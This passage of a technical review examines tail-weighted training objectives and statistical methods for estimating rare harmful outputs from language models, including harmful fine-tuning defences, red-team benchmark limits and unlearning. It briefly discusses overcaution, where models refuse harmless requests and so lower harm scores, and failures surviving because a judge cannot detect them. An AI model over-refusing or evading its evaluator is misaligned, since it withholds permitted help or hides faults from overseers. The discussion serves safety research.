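A limit on CVaR gives a less demanding guarantee. Stanford University's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* point out that a chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on the value at risk. The value at risk is never above the CVaR, so keeping the CVaR below τ is enough to satisfy the constraint. Li and colleagues add that the CVaR is at most the best bound from tilted losses. For the set of 100 at α = 10%, the value at risk is 0.1, the CVaR is 1.55 and the best tilted bound is 2.67. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (2004)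 constructs a class of cautious substitutes for general chance constraints that are easier to optimise than the original constraints.

In their experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab replace the exponential with the ramp max(1 + b × (degradation − τ), 0) and require its average to stay at or below α. This is the threshold form of CVaR with η fixed at τ − 1/b. Their main settings are τ = 0.1, b = 10 and α = 0.05, which make η zero. The ramp is then ten times the degradation, with improvements counted as zero, so the constraint limits the average degradation, counted this way, to 0.005.

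That is stricter than an ordinary limit on the mean, because improvements on some examples can't offset failures on others. But all degraded examples get the same weight, whether they degrade by 0.01 or by 3. The experiments therefore test a one-sided mean more than extra weight on the extreme tail.

### Worst examples, worst responses or worst groups?

Any of these formulas can weight examples, responses or groups, and that choice can matter more than the formula. An *example tail* consists of the training examples with the highest losses, as in the set of 100. A *response tail* consists of the worst responses the model generates, and a *group tail* consists of the worst predefined groups.

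Suppose we add the earlier prompt that fails once in 1,000 responses to the set. Its loss of about 0.001 is the lowest of the 101 examples. CVaR at α = 5% or 10% gives it no weight, and tilting at t = 2 gives it 0.05%, compared with 1% under the mean. Weighting the example tail is therefore worse than using the mean for this failure, since tilting slows the correction about twentyfold.

The loss on a real safe answer also depends on its wording. If a model always refuses a request, but with 1,000 equally likely phrasings, the loss on the one in the dataset is 6.9. Ranking by absolute loss would put that example far above the real failures in the set of 100. Entesari and Fazlyab instead measure degradation from a reference model, which removes this effect when the reference model assigns the phrasing the same probability.

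An objective that weights the response tail can still catch the one-in-1,000 failure. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, set out an objective of this kind, building on the work of Chaudhary and colleagues. They define a penalised reward for each response,

G = reward − β × log(model probability / reference probability)

and maximise, on average over prompts, the mean of G among the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt. Since low rewards are the bad ones here, the threshold form turns upside down:

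CVaR of G = maximum over η of [ η − (1/α) × average of max(η − G, 0) ]

Their training program repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and a risk level α for each. The model takes α as an input, so that users can choose a risk level later.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt and compute G for each response.
3. Predict the threshold η for each prompt and risk level with a separate small network.
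4. Change the model so as to raise the bracketed quantity. This mostly means making responses with G below η less probable, in proportion to the shortfall divided by α.
5. Adjust the threshold network, which raises η where too few responses fall below it and lowers η where too many do.

Chaudhary and colleagues, by contrast, train for one fixed risk level and do not learn a threshold. They rank the sampled responses by reward and update the model on those with the lowest rewards.

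The cap of 1/α applies to responses too. Consider a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, with no KL penalty. If a prompt produces a harmful response with probability p, and p is below α, harmful responses make up a fraction p/α of the tail and the CVaR is 1 − p/α. Its slope is 1/α times that of the average reward. At α = 5%, halving a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 50 units of training time instead of about 1,000, provided that the samples include harmful responses. The failure rate still falls as 1/s, where s is training time, but 20 times faster. Tilting the responses has a similar effect for small p, with a factor of (e^t − 1)/t, or about 29 at t = 5.

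If p is above α, the whole tail is harmful and the CVaR is zero. Lowering p slightly doesn't change that, so the model gets no signal. This would happen at any α below 90% with the peculiar phrasing from the first section, which failed nine times out of ten. Rewards that distinguish bad responses from terrible ones would restore some signal, but a very small α can still remove the incentive to fix a prompt that fails often.

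Liu and colleagues' objective selects the tail of responses separately for each prompt, then takes a plain average over prompts, so a rare prompt gets no extra weight for being one of the worst. Ranking all the responses in a batch together would give it extra weight, but the tail might then consist mostly of responses to prompts for which the reward model scores every answer low, including safe ones.

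Weighting the worst groups can single out a failure that is mild on each prompt but shared by many similar prompts. In the earlier example, one prompt in 5,000 is in the barely covered language, and the failure rate there is 5%, so the loss for choosing the safe answer is only about 0.05 on each of those prompts. If losses in all other languages are close to zero, this language is the worst group, and group DRO can raise its weight by a factor of up to 5,000. But if refusals in another language are just longer or more varied, that language could have a higher average loss, and group DRO would then upweight it instead.

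## How can anyone tell that a rare behaviour has been removed?

To find out whether an objective removed a rare failure, a developer has to measure how often the model still fails after training. The simplest way is to sample responses, label each one harmful or harmless, and count the harmful ones. The rarer the failure, the more responses this takes and the more accurate the labels must be.

### Counting failures

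A developer who sees no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because a model with failure rate p has a probability of (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−np), of producing no failures in n trials, and that probability is 5% when np is about 3. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 474,000.

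Public benchmarks are far smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviews eight test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that passes all 2,100 could still fail once in 701 responses. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the corresponding bound is one in 174.

Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose training on the mean loss leaves a failure rate of one in 10,000 and a tail-weighted objective halves it to one in 20,000. In 100,000 responses from each model, we would expect ten failures and five, and roughly one time in eight the better model would do no better than the other. The usual formula for the number of responses needed from each model is

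n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ = 1.64 allows a 5% chance of seeing an improvement that isn't there, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a halving from one in 10,000 then takes about 371,000 responses from each model. Kaur gets 3,679 for a halving from 1%, so a failure that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as many responses. Larger improvements take fewer, and a tenfold cut from one in 10,000 would take roughly 84,000 per model.

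Kaur calculates that about 46,000 trials without a failure would shift the odds tenfold towards the lower of the two rates. But a model with the lower rate would produce such a run only one time in ten, so waiting for one doesn't solve the problem.

All these figures assume independent trials, but responses to the same prompt, or to prompts written from one template, tend to fail together. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same cluster. If ρ is 0.1, 300,000 responses made up of 100 samples from each of 3,000 prompts provide only about as much information as 27,500 independent responses.

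Sampling each prompt only once can also miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An automatic judge labelled the responses, and if it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, the figure would be 63% even if no response were harmful. The figure for Olmo-3-7B, another of the models, was only 17.9%, so the judge probably made such errors much less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

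### Errors by the judge

Few developers can have people read 371,000 responses, so a classifier or another language model usually labels them. Suppose this judge catches every harmful response but also flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It will flag 0.510% of responses from the model that fails once in 10,000 and 0.505% from the model that fails once in 20,000. With 371,000 responses from each, that is about 1,892 flags against 1,873, and chance typically moves the difference by about 60. Telling the two models apart with this judge would take about 25 million responses from each.

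Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the flagged rate with a formula from 1978. For harmful responses it becomes

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

where recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches. They estimate both error rates from a sample that people have also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. For a rare failure this uncertainty is overwhelming. If the false-positive rate is really 0.49% and not 0.50%, the corrected rate is wrong by one in 10,000, which is as large as the rate the developer wants to measure. Pinning the false-positive rate down to within one in 20,000 would take human labels on about 7.6 million harmless responses.

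Real judges can be much worse than this imaginary one. The evaluator used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones, and it had the best balance of errors among the candidates. The benchmark's developers had tuned it to miss few hazardous responses, which raises the number of false alarms. They consider it stable enough to rank systems against a fixed reference, but not to measure precise failure rates.

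A remedy for false alarms that takes less work is to have people check only the flagged responses, about 1,900 per model in the example above. But this doesn't find the failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. With recall that low, 300,000 responses without a flag would rule out only failure rates above one in 20,000. Recall may also be close to zero for one kind of failure. This risk is greater when the judge also supplied the reward during training, because the failures that remain are then likely to be the ones it doesn't detect.

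### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small test

Some failures depend mainly on the prompt, and for these Jones and colleagues estimate how bad the worst of many prompts will be from a much smaller set. Their method uses the elicitation probability of each prompt, and works as follows:

1. Draw a test set, for example 1,000 prompts, from the same distribution as the prompts the model will meet in use.
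2. Measure each prompt's elicitation probability p. If the failure is one specific text, the model's own token probabilities give p directly, however small it is. Otherwise, sample many responses.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) as a function of ψ.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

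Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, gives the reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the largest values approach a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of its upper tail is nearly linear. If p is a prompt's elicitation probability, this means that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of test prompts have elicitation probabilities above 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 0.001. The factor is then 0.75, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 0.02, or one harmful response in 49.

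Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error fell to a factor of 16 to 29. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts.

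These errors are acceptable for a warning that a serious failure is likely at scale, but too large to show that one objective halved a failure rate. The fit also depends on just ten prompts, and a small test set may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts resemble those in use, and they did not study what happens when the two differ. In an otherwise safe model, the peculiar phrasing from the first section wouldn't lie on any line through the other prompts. Tail-weighted training might also change the shape of the tail that the forecast relies on, if it lowers the elicitation probabilities of the very worst training prompts and little else. A developer using this method to compare objectives would therefore want to check at least one forecast per objective against a large direct count.

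### Amplifying the failure

Other failures occur rarely on a prompt the developer already knows. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make such a failure common, measure how often it then occurs, and use the result to estimate its rate in the original model.

Their main example is Qwen3-8B, a model with downloadable weights, which they fine-tuned to write secure code. The prompt asks for one line of code that compares two secret tokens. A secure comparison takes the same time whatever the tokens are. The failure is a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. A simple program can detect this failure, so judge error is small. A sample of 2,000 responses typically contained no failures, either before or after fine-tuning. Measuring the two failure rates directly took a few hundred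 thousand responses and confirmed that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer.

ALE has three steps:

1. *Amplify.* At each token, take the difference between the log-probabilities of the base model and the fine-tuned model, multiply it by a strength k, add it to the base model's log-probabilities, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. At k = −1 this gives the fine-tuned model and at k = 0 the base model. A positive k pushes past the base model in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning, so the failure that fine-tuning suppressed becomes more common.
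2. *Locate.* Sample responses at a range of strengths, without labelling them, and measure their KL divergence from the base model. This gives a rough picture of how the failure rate rises with k. Its logarithm typically climbs at a steady slope for a while and then levels off as nearly every response fails. Choose the strongest amplification within the last steady stretch.
3. *Estimate.* Sample and label about 1,000 new responses at that strength. They give the failure rate there and the slope of its logarithm, and a straight line with that slope leads back to k = 0 and k = −1.

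One batch is enough to estimate the slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing texts, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over sampled failures, of how fast each text's log-probability changes with k. The token probabilities from step 1 give this rate of change for every failure in the batch.

For the token comparison, step 2 gave k = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 responses (12%) failed. The fine-tuned model lies 5.5 units away. If the slope were 1.6 (an invented figure), the model's failure rate would be 0.12 × exp(−5.5 × 1.6), or about one in 55,000. Over that distance, an error of 0.2 in the slope would change the result threefold. An earlier version of the method, which fitted a line to four labelled batches, used 4,096 responses, about 87 times fewer than brute force. Its estimates came within a factor of about 2.5 of both direct counts.

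Reichherzer and colleagues then compared ALE with direct counts on 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. ALE was within a factor of three on 37 of them. Its largest errors were on longer programs, where it gave one rate about eight times too low and another five times too high. They also tried importance sampling, which counts each amplified failure in proportion to how much more or less probable it is in the original model. This method doesn't need ALE's straight line, but it can't count a failure that the amplified model hardly ever writes. For one program it gave a rate 77 times too low, while ALE's was only 31% too high. Angell and colleagues use the same principle as importance sampling with a different way of making the model unsafe, and report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

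Amplification also reduces the effect of the judge's errors. With the invented slope above, a judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe responses would change the final estimate by a factor of about 1.5, whereas in a direct count these false flags would far outnumber the real failures. But the straight-line extrapolation can be wrong without any warning. For one program, 68% of amplified responses failed, and extrapolating from there would have overestimated the two direct rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the responses fail, but Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after seeing the direct count.

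To compare two objectives, a developer could run ALE once for each fine-tuned model. Both runs would also estimate the failure rate of the shared base model, so if those two estimates disagreed, at least one would be wrong. Estimates accurate to within a factor of three would probably reveal a hundredfold improvement but not a twofold one. ALE has so far been tested only on Qwen3-8B, with short pieces of code and fixed prompts, and it needs full token probabilities from both models. Other estimators avoid some of these requirements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more computation to half-written responses that look likely to end in failure. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing estimators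 can be biased or return zero for the rarest events, so a low estimate needs checking just as a count of zero failures does.

### When the automatic scorer and people disagree

A developer may care how bad the worst responses are as well as how many there are. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit the CVaR of harm as people would score it, even though only an automatic scorer is available once the model is in use.

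In one method, researchers first have people score several responses to each of a set of calibration prompts. For every possible cutoff on the automatic score, they keep the responses below the cutoff and record the worst human score among them for each prompt. They then compute the CVaR of these worst scores over all prompts and add a margin for sampling error, which gives an upper bound. They choose the highest cutoff for which this bound stays within the limit at that cutoff and at every stricter one. In use, the system samples responses until one scores below the cutoff. A poor scorer leads to a stricter cutoff and more sampling, but with enough calibration data the guarantee holds no matter how poorly the automatic scores match human scores.

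In the test, Llama 2 7B wrote 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text. A toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it served as the automatic scorer. The CVaR stayed within its limit even when the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.57. But the most extreme tail tested was the worst 10% of prompts. With 6,000 calibration prompts, that tail held 600, while a tail of the worst one in 10,000 would hold less than one. The guarantee also covers only prompts like those in the calibration set, and it applies to the model together with its filter. The filter can let a model pass without making the model itself any less likely to write something harmful, so this kind of certificate can't show that training removed the behaviour.

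### What a fair comparison has to report

The first requirement is a failure rate with a confidence interval, measured on models that share the same base model and training data and whose settings were tuned with equal care. This means reporting the exact numbers of failures and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% with no number of trials may not mean that there were no failures. It also matters whether failures are counted per prompt or per response. Kaur cites the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, which counted four failing prompts out of 328 but sampled five responses to each, so readers can't work out the failure rate per response. The confidence interval covers only the randomness in sampling from one trained model. Training again with a different random seed may change the failure rate by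 more, so each objective needs several training runs.

Severity should be measured separately, because a training objective might remove rude replies but leave instructions for making poison gas. A CVaR over all responses is too coarse to measure this. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, harmful responses make up only 0.2% of the worst 5%. Once evaluators have found enough failures, scoring the severity of those failures is more informative.

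The test must also include triggers that were absent from training, since a model may learn to refuse only one phrasing. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the rewording raised the estimated probability that Phi-4, a small model, would give a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A test should therefore include at least mild rewordings. In a template for reporting, Kaur also asks for results on whole families of attack that the developer held out.

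Finally, a model that refuses everything never fails, so every comparison has to count refusals of harmless requests. XSTest, a common test of this, has 250 safe prompts, but detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 4% would take about 900 for each model, so a small test can miss a real increase. If a model trained with a tail-weighted objective fails less but refuses more, the fair comparison is with a model trained on the mean loss with enough extra weight on safety to refuse equally often.

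## Do these objectives reduce harm when the training examples are fixed?

Researchers have tried tail-weighted objectives on supervised, preference and unlearning data, where the training examples are fixed in advance. Two of the experiments below measured harmful responses, and both found fewer than after ordinary training. But these harms were common, since even the models trained with tail-weighted objectives responded harmfully to at least a fifth of the test prompts in the main results. An ideal test would change only the rule for combining the losses and then count rare failures, and none of the experiments below does both.

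### Harmful fine-tuning as a test bed

Both of those experiments study *harmful fine-tuning*, later training that erodes the safety a model has learned. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a small share of harmful examples in a customer's dataset can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) add in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* that entirely harmless data can also weaken a model's safety. This is a practical problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models.

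The standard test has two training stages. Researchers first align a model by training it on risky prompts paired with safe answers. They then fine-tune it on an ordinary task, such as classifying film reviews, with some harmful prompts and answers mixed in. A defence can act during either stage or afterwards. After training, the researchers send the model several hundred harmful prompts and use a classifier to label the responses. The *harmful score* is the share of responses flagged as harmful. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses 699 prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labelled for harm. Researchers also measure accuracy on the ordinary task to see whether the model still learned it.

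This test measures how well a defence preserves existing safety, which may be easier than removing a failure that safety training left behind. It is also too small to rule out rare failures. With one response to each of 700 prompts, finding no harmful responses would rule out only failure rates above about one in 233. Every test prompt is a harmful request, so a harmful score of 35% doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see harm.

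### A filter on the fine-tuning gradient

Entesari and Fazlyab use their chance constraint during the second stage, with the aligned model as the reference. They change the task update only if it would break the constraint, whereas many defences add a safety loss to the task loss with a fixed weight.

Let L be the task loss, and let g be the average of the ramp described earlier minus α, so that the constraint holds when g is zero or less. Each training step works as follows:

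1. Draw ten task examples and ten safety examples.
2. Compute the gradient of L on the task examples, and both g and its gradient on the safety examples.
3. Check whether the ordinary direction d = −∇L satisfies ∇g · d ≤ −κg, where κ sets how quickly a violation has to shrink.
4. If it does, use it. If not, subtract just enough of ∇g to satisfy the condition.

The result is the direction closest to ordinary fine-tuning that meets the condition:

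d = −∇L − λ∇g, where λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²)

Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to one divided by the learning rate. A step changes g by approximately the learning rate times ∇g · d, so the condition requires a single step to remove the whole violation. If g is below zero, the step can raise it to zero but no further. These limits hold only approximately in practice, because ten examples give a noisy estimate of g and the optimiser, AdamW, rescales the steps. At their learning rate κ is 100,000, so even a small violation can produce a safety correction much larger than the task gradient.

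In one of the main experiments, Qwen-3.5-4B, a model with downloadable weights, was aligned and then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples for 20 passes. Half the examples were film reviews to classify as positive or negative, taken from the SST-2 dataset, and the other half were harmful prompts with harmful answers. The fine-tuning was repeated with three random seeds. The harmful score on 700 new prompts was 0.546 without a defence and 0.340 with the filter, a difference of about 144 harmful responses. Accuracy on film reviews fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%.

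SafeLoRA, a defence that adjusts the weights after fine-tuning, scored 0.363. The filter's score had a standard deviation of 0.032 across seeds, so the two may be equally good. The filter remained effective as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 50%. Its score rose only from 0.311 to 0.340, while the undefended score rose from 0.425 to 0.546.

The worst responses improved less clearly. The classifier gives each response a probability of being harmful, and Entesari and Fazlyab report percentiles of this probability over the 700 prompts:

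| Qwen-3.5-4B, film reviews | Harmful score | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.430 | 0.365 | 0.707 | 0.938 |
| Aligned reference model | 0.350 | 0.296 | 0.738 | 0.961 |
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 0.546 | 0.446 | 0.890 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuned, SafeLoRA | 0.363 | 0.298 | 0.721 | 0.970 |
| Fine-tuned, gradient filter | 0.340 | 0.272 | 0.726 | 0.947 |

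At the 99th percentile, the filter scored 0.947, better than the aligned model it started from (0.961) but slightly worse than the original model before any safety alignment (0.938). Alignment and the filter together made the typical response safer but left the worst 1% about as bad as before. In every row, the classifier was at least 93% confident that the roughly seven responses in that 1% were harmful.

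These percentiles understate some of the change, because a large change in odds is only a small change in probability when the probability is near 1. The filter cut the odds at the 99th percentile from 124:1 with no defence to about 18:1, a larger factor than at the median. But the classifier's confidence doesn't measure severity, so a response that is certainly rude could score higher than one that might help someone make a weapon.

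The filter did not have the best tail on every task. SafeLoRA's 99th percentile was lower on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic (0.957 compared with 0.961), and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (0.947 compared with 0.977). SafeLoRA kept harm low on GSM8K partly by preventing the model from learning. The model solved 13.5% of the problems with SafeLoRA, compared with 26.7% with the filter and 63.3% without a defence.

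### Did the tail weighting cause the improvement?

The filter changes both how training combines the safety losses and how it corrects the updates, so either change could explain a lower harmful score. The main settings (τ = 0.1 and a ramp slope b of 10) give every degraded safety example the same weight, however severe the degradation.

The constraint is also so strict that it has little to do with extreme cases. With α = 0.05, the degradations in a batch of ten can total at most 0.05, a limit reached if a single safe answer becomes 5% less probable. Entesari and Fazlyab define the loss as a sum over all the tokens in an answer, so tiny changes spread over a long answer would be enough to reach it. The filter therefore probably intervenes often. Its corrections amount to safety training, which may account for much of its effect.

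A test of the ramp's slope supports the same conclusion. With b = 1, the ramp becomes max(0.9 + degradation, 0). Every safety example then gets equal weight unless its loss has fallen by more than 0.9, so the weight is spread over more examples. The constraint on the ramp's average also becomes stricter. The ramp is never less than 0.9 + degradation, so keeping its average at or below 0.05 requires an average degradation of −0.85 or less. This means the safe answers must become, on a geometric average, at least 2.3 times as probable as under the reference model.

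This setting did better than b = 10 on both overall harm (a harmful score of 0.303 instead of 0.320) and the tail (a 99th percentile of 0.902 instead of 0.930). Spreading the weight more evenly therefore didn't hurt, though the stricter demand may explain the gain. The difference could also be noise, since the main settings gave a 99th percentile of 0.930 in this test but averaged 0.947 in the three main runs.

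The parameter α, which is meant to set how many bad exceptions the constraint allows, also made little difference. Harmful scores stayed between 0.300 and 0.320 as α rose from 0.01 to 0.2, with no clear trend. With b = 10, this increase raises the permitted average degradation only from 0.001 to 0.02, so every setting requires the model to stay very close to the reference on the safety examples.

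The obvious control would keep the same filter but limit the mean degradation. Proposition 2.1 shows that such a limit can permit bad exceptions, and this run would test whether it does in practice. Entesari and Fazlyab report no such run, even in their appendix. They report the reverse comparison, which keeps the constraint and replaces the filter with a penalty that adjusts during training. The harmful scores were almost the same on film reviews (0.311 for the penalty and 0.317 for the filter), but the filter did much better on school mathematics (0.380 for the penalty and 0.303 for the filter). So how training enforces the constraint can matter a good deal, separately from the weighting.

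SafeGrad, another of the tested defences, is the closest to the missing control. It also changes the task gradient when that gradient conflicts with a safety gradient, and it scored 0.445 on film reviews. But it measures safety by KL divergence and corrects the gradient differently, so we can't attribute the gap of about ten percentage points to tail weighting.

### A constraint is only as good as its reference

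The filter is designed to keep the model as safe as the reference model, so its benefit is limited when the reference is unsafe. On two of the three models, the alignment stage raised the harmful score, from 0.434 to 0.546 for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 0.553 to 0.786 for Llama-3.1-8B. After fine-tuning on film reviews with the filter, the scores were 0.539 and 0.776. The filter preserved the aligned models' behaviour, but both models were still more harmful than before alignment.

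A safer reference helped less than one might expect. Entesari and Fazlyab also started from a version of Qwen-3.5-4B aligned with *Antibody*. This model had a harmful score of 0.204. Training it on film reviews with the filter raised the score to 0.378, while using Antibody's second stage raised it to 0.273. The filter did better on school mathematics, with a score of 0.347 against 0.519 for Antibody's second stage.

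Entesari and Fazlyab attribute this partly to the loss on the safety examples, which doesn't capture all the safety that Antibody's alignment adds. They also hadn't retuned the settings for the new reference. Either way, a model can stay close to its reference on the safety set while becoming more harmful on other prompts. This is a serious weakness for rare failures, because the safety set may contain no examples of them.

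### Groups of examples that are easy to forget

Chen and colleagues better isolate the effect of the weighting rule. They apply group DRO during alignment, before the harmful fine-tuning begins, because some safety examples are much easier to forget than others. When they fine-tuned an aligned model on several tasks and with different shares of harmful data, its responses to many of the same examples turned from safe to harmful each time.

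To find these examples in advance, they run a rehearsal. They fine-tune an aligned model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with 10% harmful data mixed in, and repeatedly check its responses to the alignment prompts. An example whose response turns harmful at least once goes into a "vulnerable" group, and all the others go into an "invulnerable" one. They then align a model with group DRO over the two groups, using a loss that anticipates later changes to the parameters:

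f = (1 − λ) × loss at current parameters + λ × loss at perturbed parameters

The perturbation is a small step in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest. The number λ, which is unrelated to the λ in the gradient filter, rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the safe answers and then learns to keep them when its parameters shift. Each batch comes from a single group, drawn with probability q_g. The program then updates q_g as in ordinary group DRO, but with f / q_g in place of the loss. Dividing by q_g compensates for the less frequent updates to groups that are rarely drawn.

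Chen and colleagues aligned a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 safe examples and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 task examples, of which 10% were harmful. On film reviews, the harmful score was 32.9% with ordinary alignment and 20.0% with their method, and task accuracy was 91% with both. Their method reduced the average score over four tasks from 34.5% to 24.8%. It also reduced the score from 23.1% to 12.4% when the film-review data contained nothing harmful.

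They then changed parts of the method one at a time, again on film reviews:

| Alignment method | Harmful score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Full method without groups | 26.4% |
| Fixed sampling based on group size | 28.6% |
| Sampling from the vulnerable group only | 29.3% |
| Sampling from the invulnerable group only | 34.0% |
| Full method, with 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.1% |
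| Full method | 20.0% |

About half of the improvement appears when training uses no groups, so it probably comes from the perturbation. Adding groups and adaptive sampling produces the other half. This second half is the best evidence in these experiments that a tail-weighted objective reduces harm, because the comparison changes little except how training treats the two groups.

Fixed sampling by inverse group size did worse than using no groups at all, which is harder to explain. It normally gives each group an equal share, and Chen and colleagues expect their adaptive sampler to approach equal shares too. Perhaps the order in which the model sees the groups matters, or perhaps results vary a lot between training runs. The random choice of test prompts would typically change such a difference by only two or three percentage points, but the paper gives no results for repeated training runs.

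The method may also transfer to other models. Chen and colleagues reused the groups from the Llama rehearsal to align Qwen2.5-7B, and the harmful score after five passes of fine-tuning was 22.1% instead of 33.1%, so a developer might need only one rehearsal for several models. But the rehearsal can only find examples that break under the particular data it uses, and it cannot detect a failure that no alignment prompt triggers.

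Like the gradient filter, this method preserves safety that earlier training produced, and the harm it reduces is common. Chen and colleagues don't report harmful scores for the two groups separately, so the lower average could come from large gains on the vulnerable kind of prompt, which is what group DRO is meant to produce, or from small gains on all prompts.

Neither study counted refusals of harmless requests. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many safety examples can make a model reject harmless queries, and such overcaution would tend to lower its harmful score too. A model could learn to judge film reviews accurately and still be overcautious on other tasks. Chen and colleagues' model scored 40.1 on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, compared with 39.7 for the ordinary model, which offers some reassurance.

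### Making a model forget the hardest examples

Unlearning is closer to removing a failure, because it starts from something the model already does. Developers use it to make a model forget private or copyrighted text. They train the model to make the answers in a "forget set" less probable, and train it on a "retain set" to preserve its other knowledge. In *BalDRO*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that some facts disappear quickly while others persist, and used tail weighting to make forgetting more even.

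There is a good reason to think tail weighting would help here. The simplest unlearning method minimises the log-probability of each answer in the forget set. This has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the mean by making facts the model has already forgotten ever less probable. The earlier defence of the mean, that it is lowest only when every loss is at its minimum, doesn't apply because there is no minimum to reach. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a later method, reduces this problem with the loss

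loss = (2/a) × log[1 + (model probability / reference probability)^a]

where a is a positive constant. This loss levels off at zero as the answer becomes improbable, so forgotten facts soon stop influencing the updates.

Shao and colleagues add tail weighting to NPO and two other unlearning losses in two ways. The first trains only on the half of each batch with the highest losses. This is the batch method for CVaR with α = 50%, though they describe it as a form of group DRO. The second uses the tilted loss. Both keep the underlying loss and change only how the examples are combined, so this is a cleaner test of tail weighting than either of the safety experiments.

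The main test is TOFU, in which Llama-2-7B first learns invented facts about 200 fictional authors and then has to forget 1% of them. The main measure, "forget quality", compares the model with one that never saw the facts to be forgotten. With NPO, forget quality rose from 0.77 under the mean objective to 0.92 under the worst-half objective and 0.99 under tilting.

This improvement is smaller than it looks. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A high value means only that the test did not detect a difference between the models. The forget set has 40 questions, and with samples of that size, 0.77 corresponds to a gap of 6/40 and 0.99 to a gap of 4/40, so the gap shrank by only two questions. On a forget set five times as large, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.71 with the worst-half objective and to 0.96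 with tilting, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

Forget quality also depended on the amount of tilt. With equal weight on the forget and retain losses, it was 0.58 at t = 0.1, 0.77 at t = 0.2, 0.99 at t = 0.5 and 0.40 at t = 1. A very small tilt should behave almost like the mean, yet t = 0.1 scored well below ordinary NPO, which scored 0.77. Differences in other settings or between runs may therefore be about as large as the effect of tilting. Shao and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and retain weight for every method, but the tilted method had one more setting to tune, which gave it more chances of a good result.

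With a different underlying loss, SatImp, tilting made forgetting worse by one measure. SatImp weights individual tokens by how confidently the model predicts them. The measure was extraction strength, which is how readily the model reproduces an answer when given its beginning. It was 0.20 with SatImp alone, 0.45 with tilting, and 0.16 with training on the worst half. With NPO as the underlying loss, both tilting and training on the worst half lowered extraction strength.

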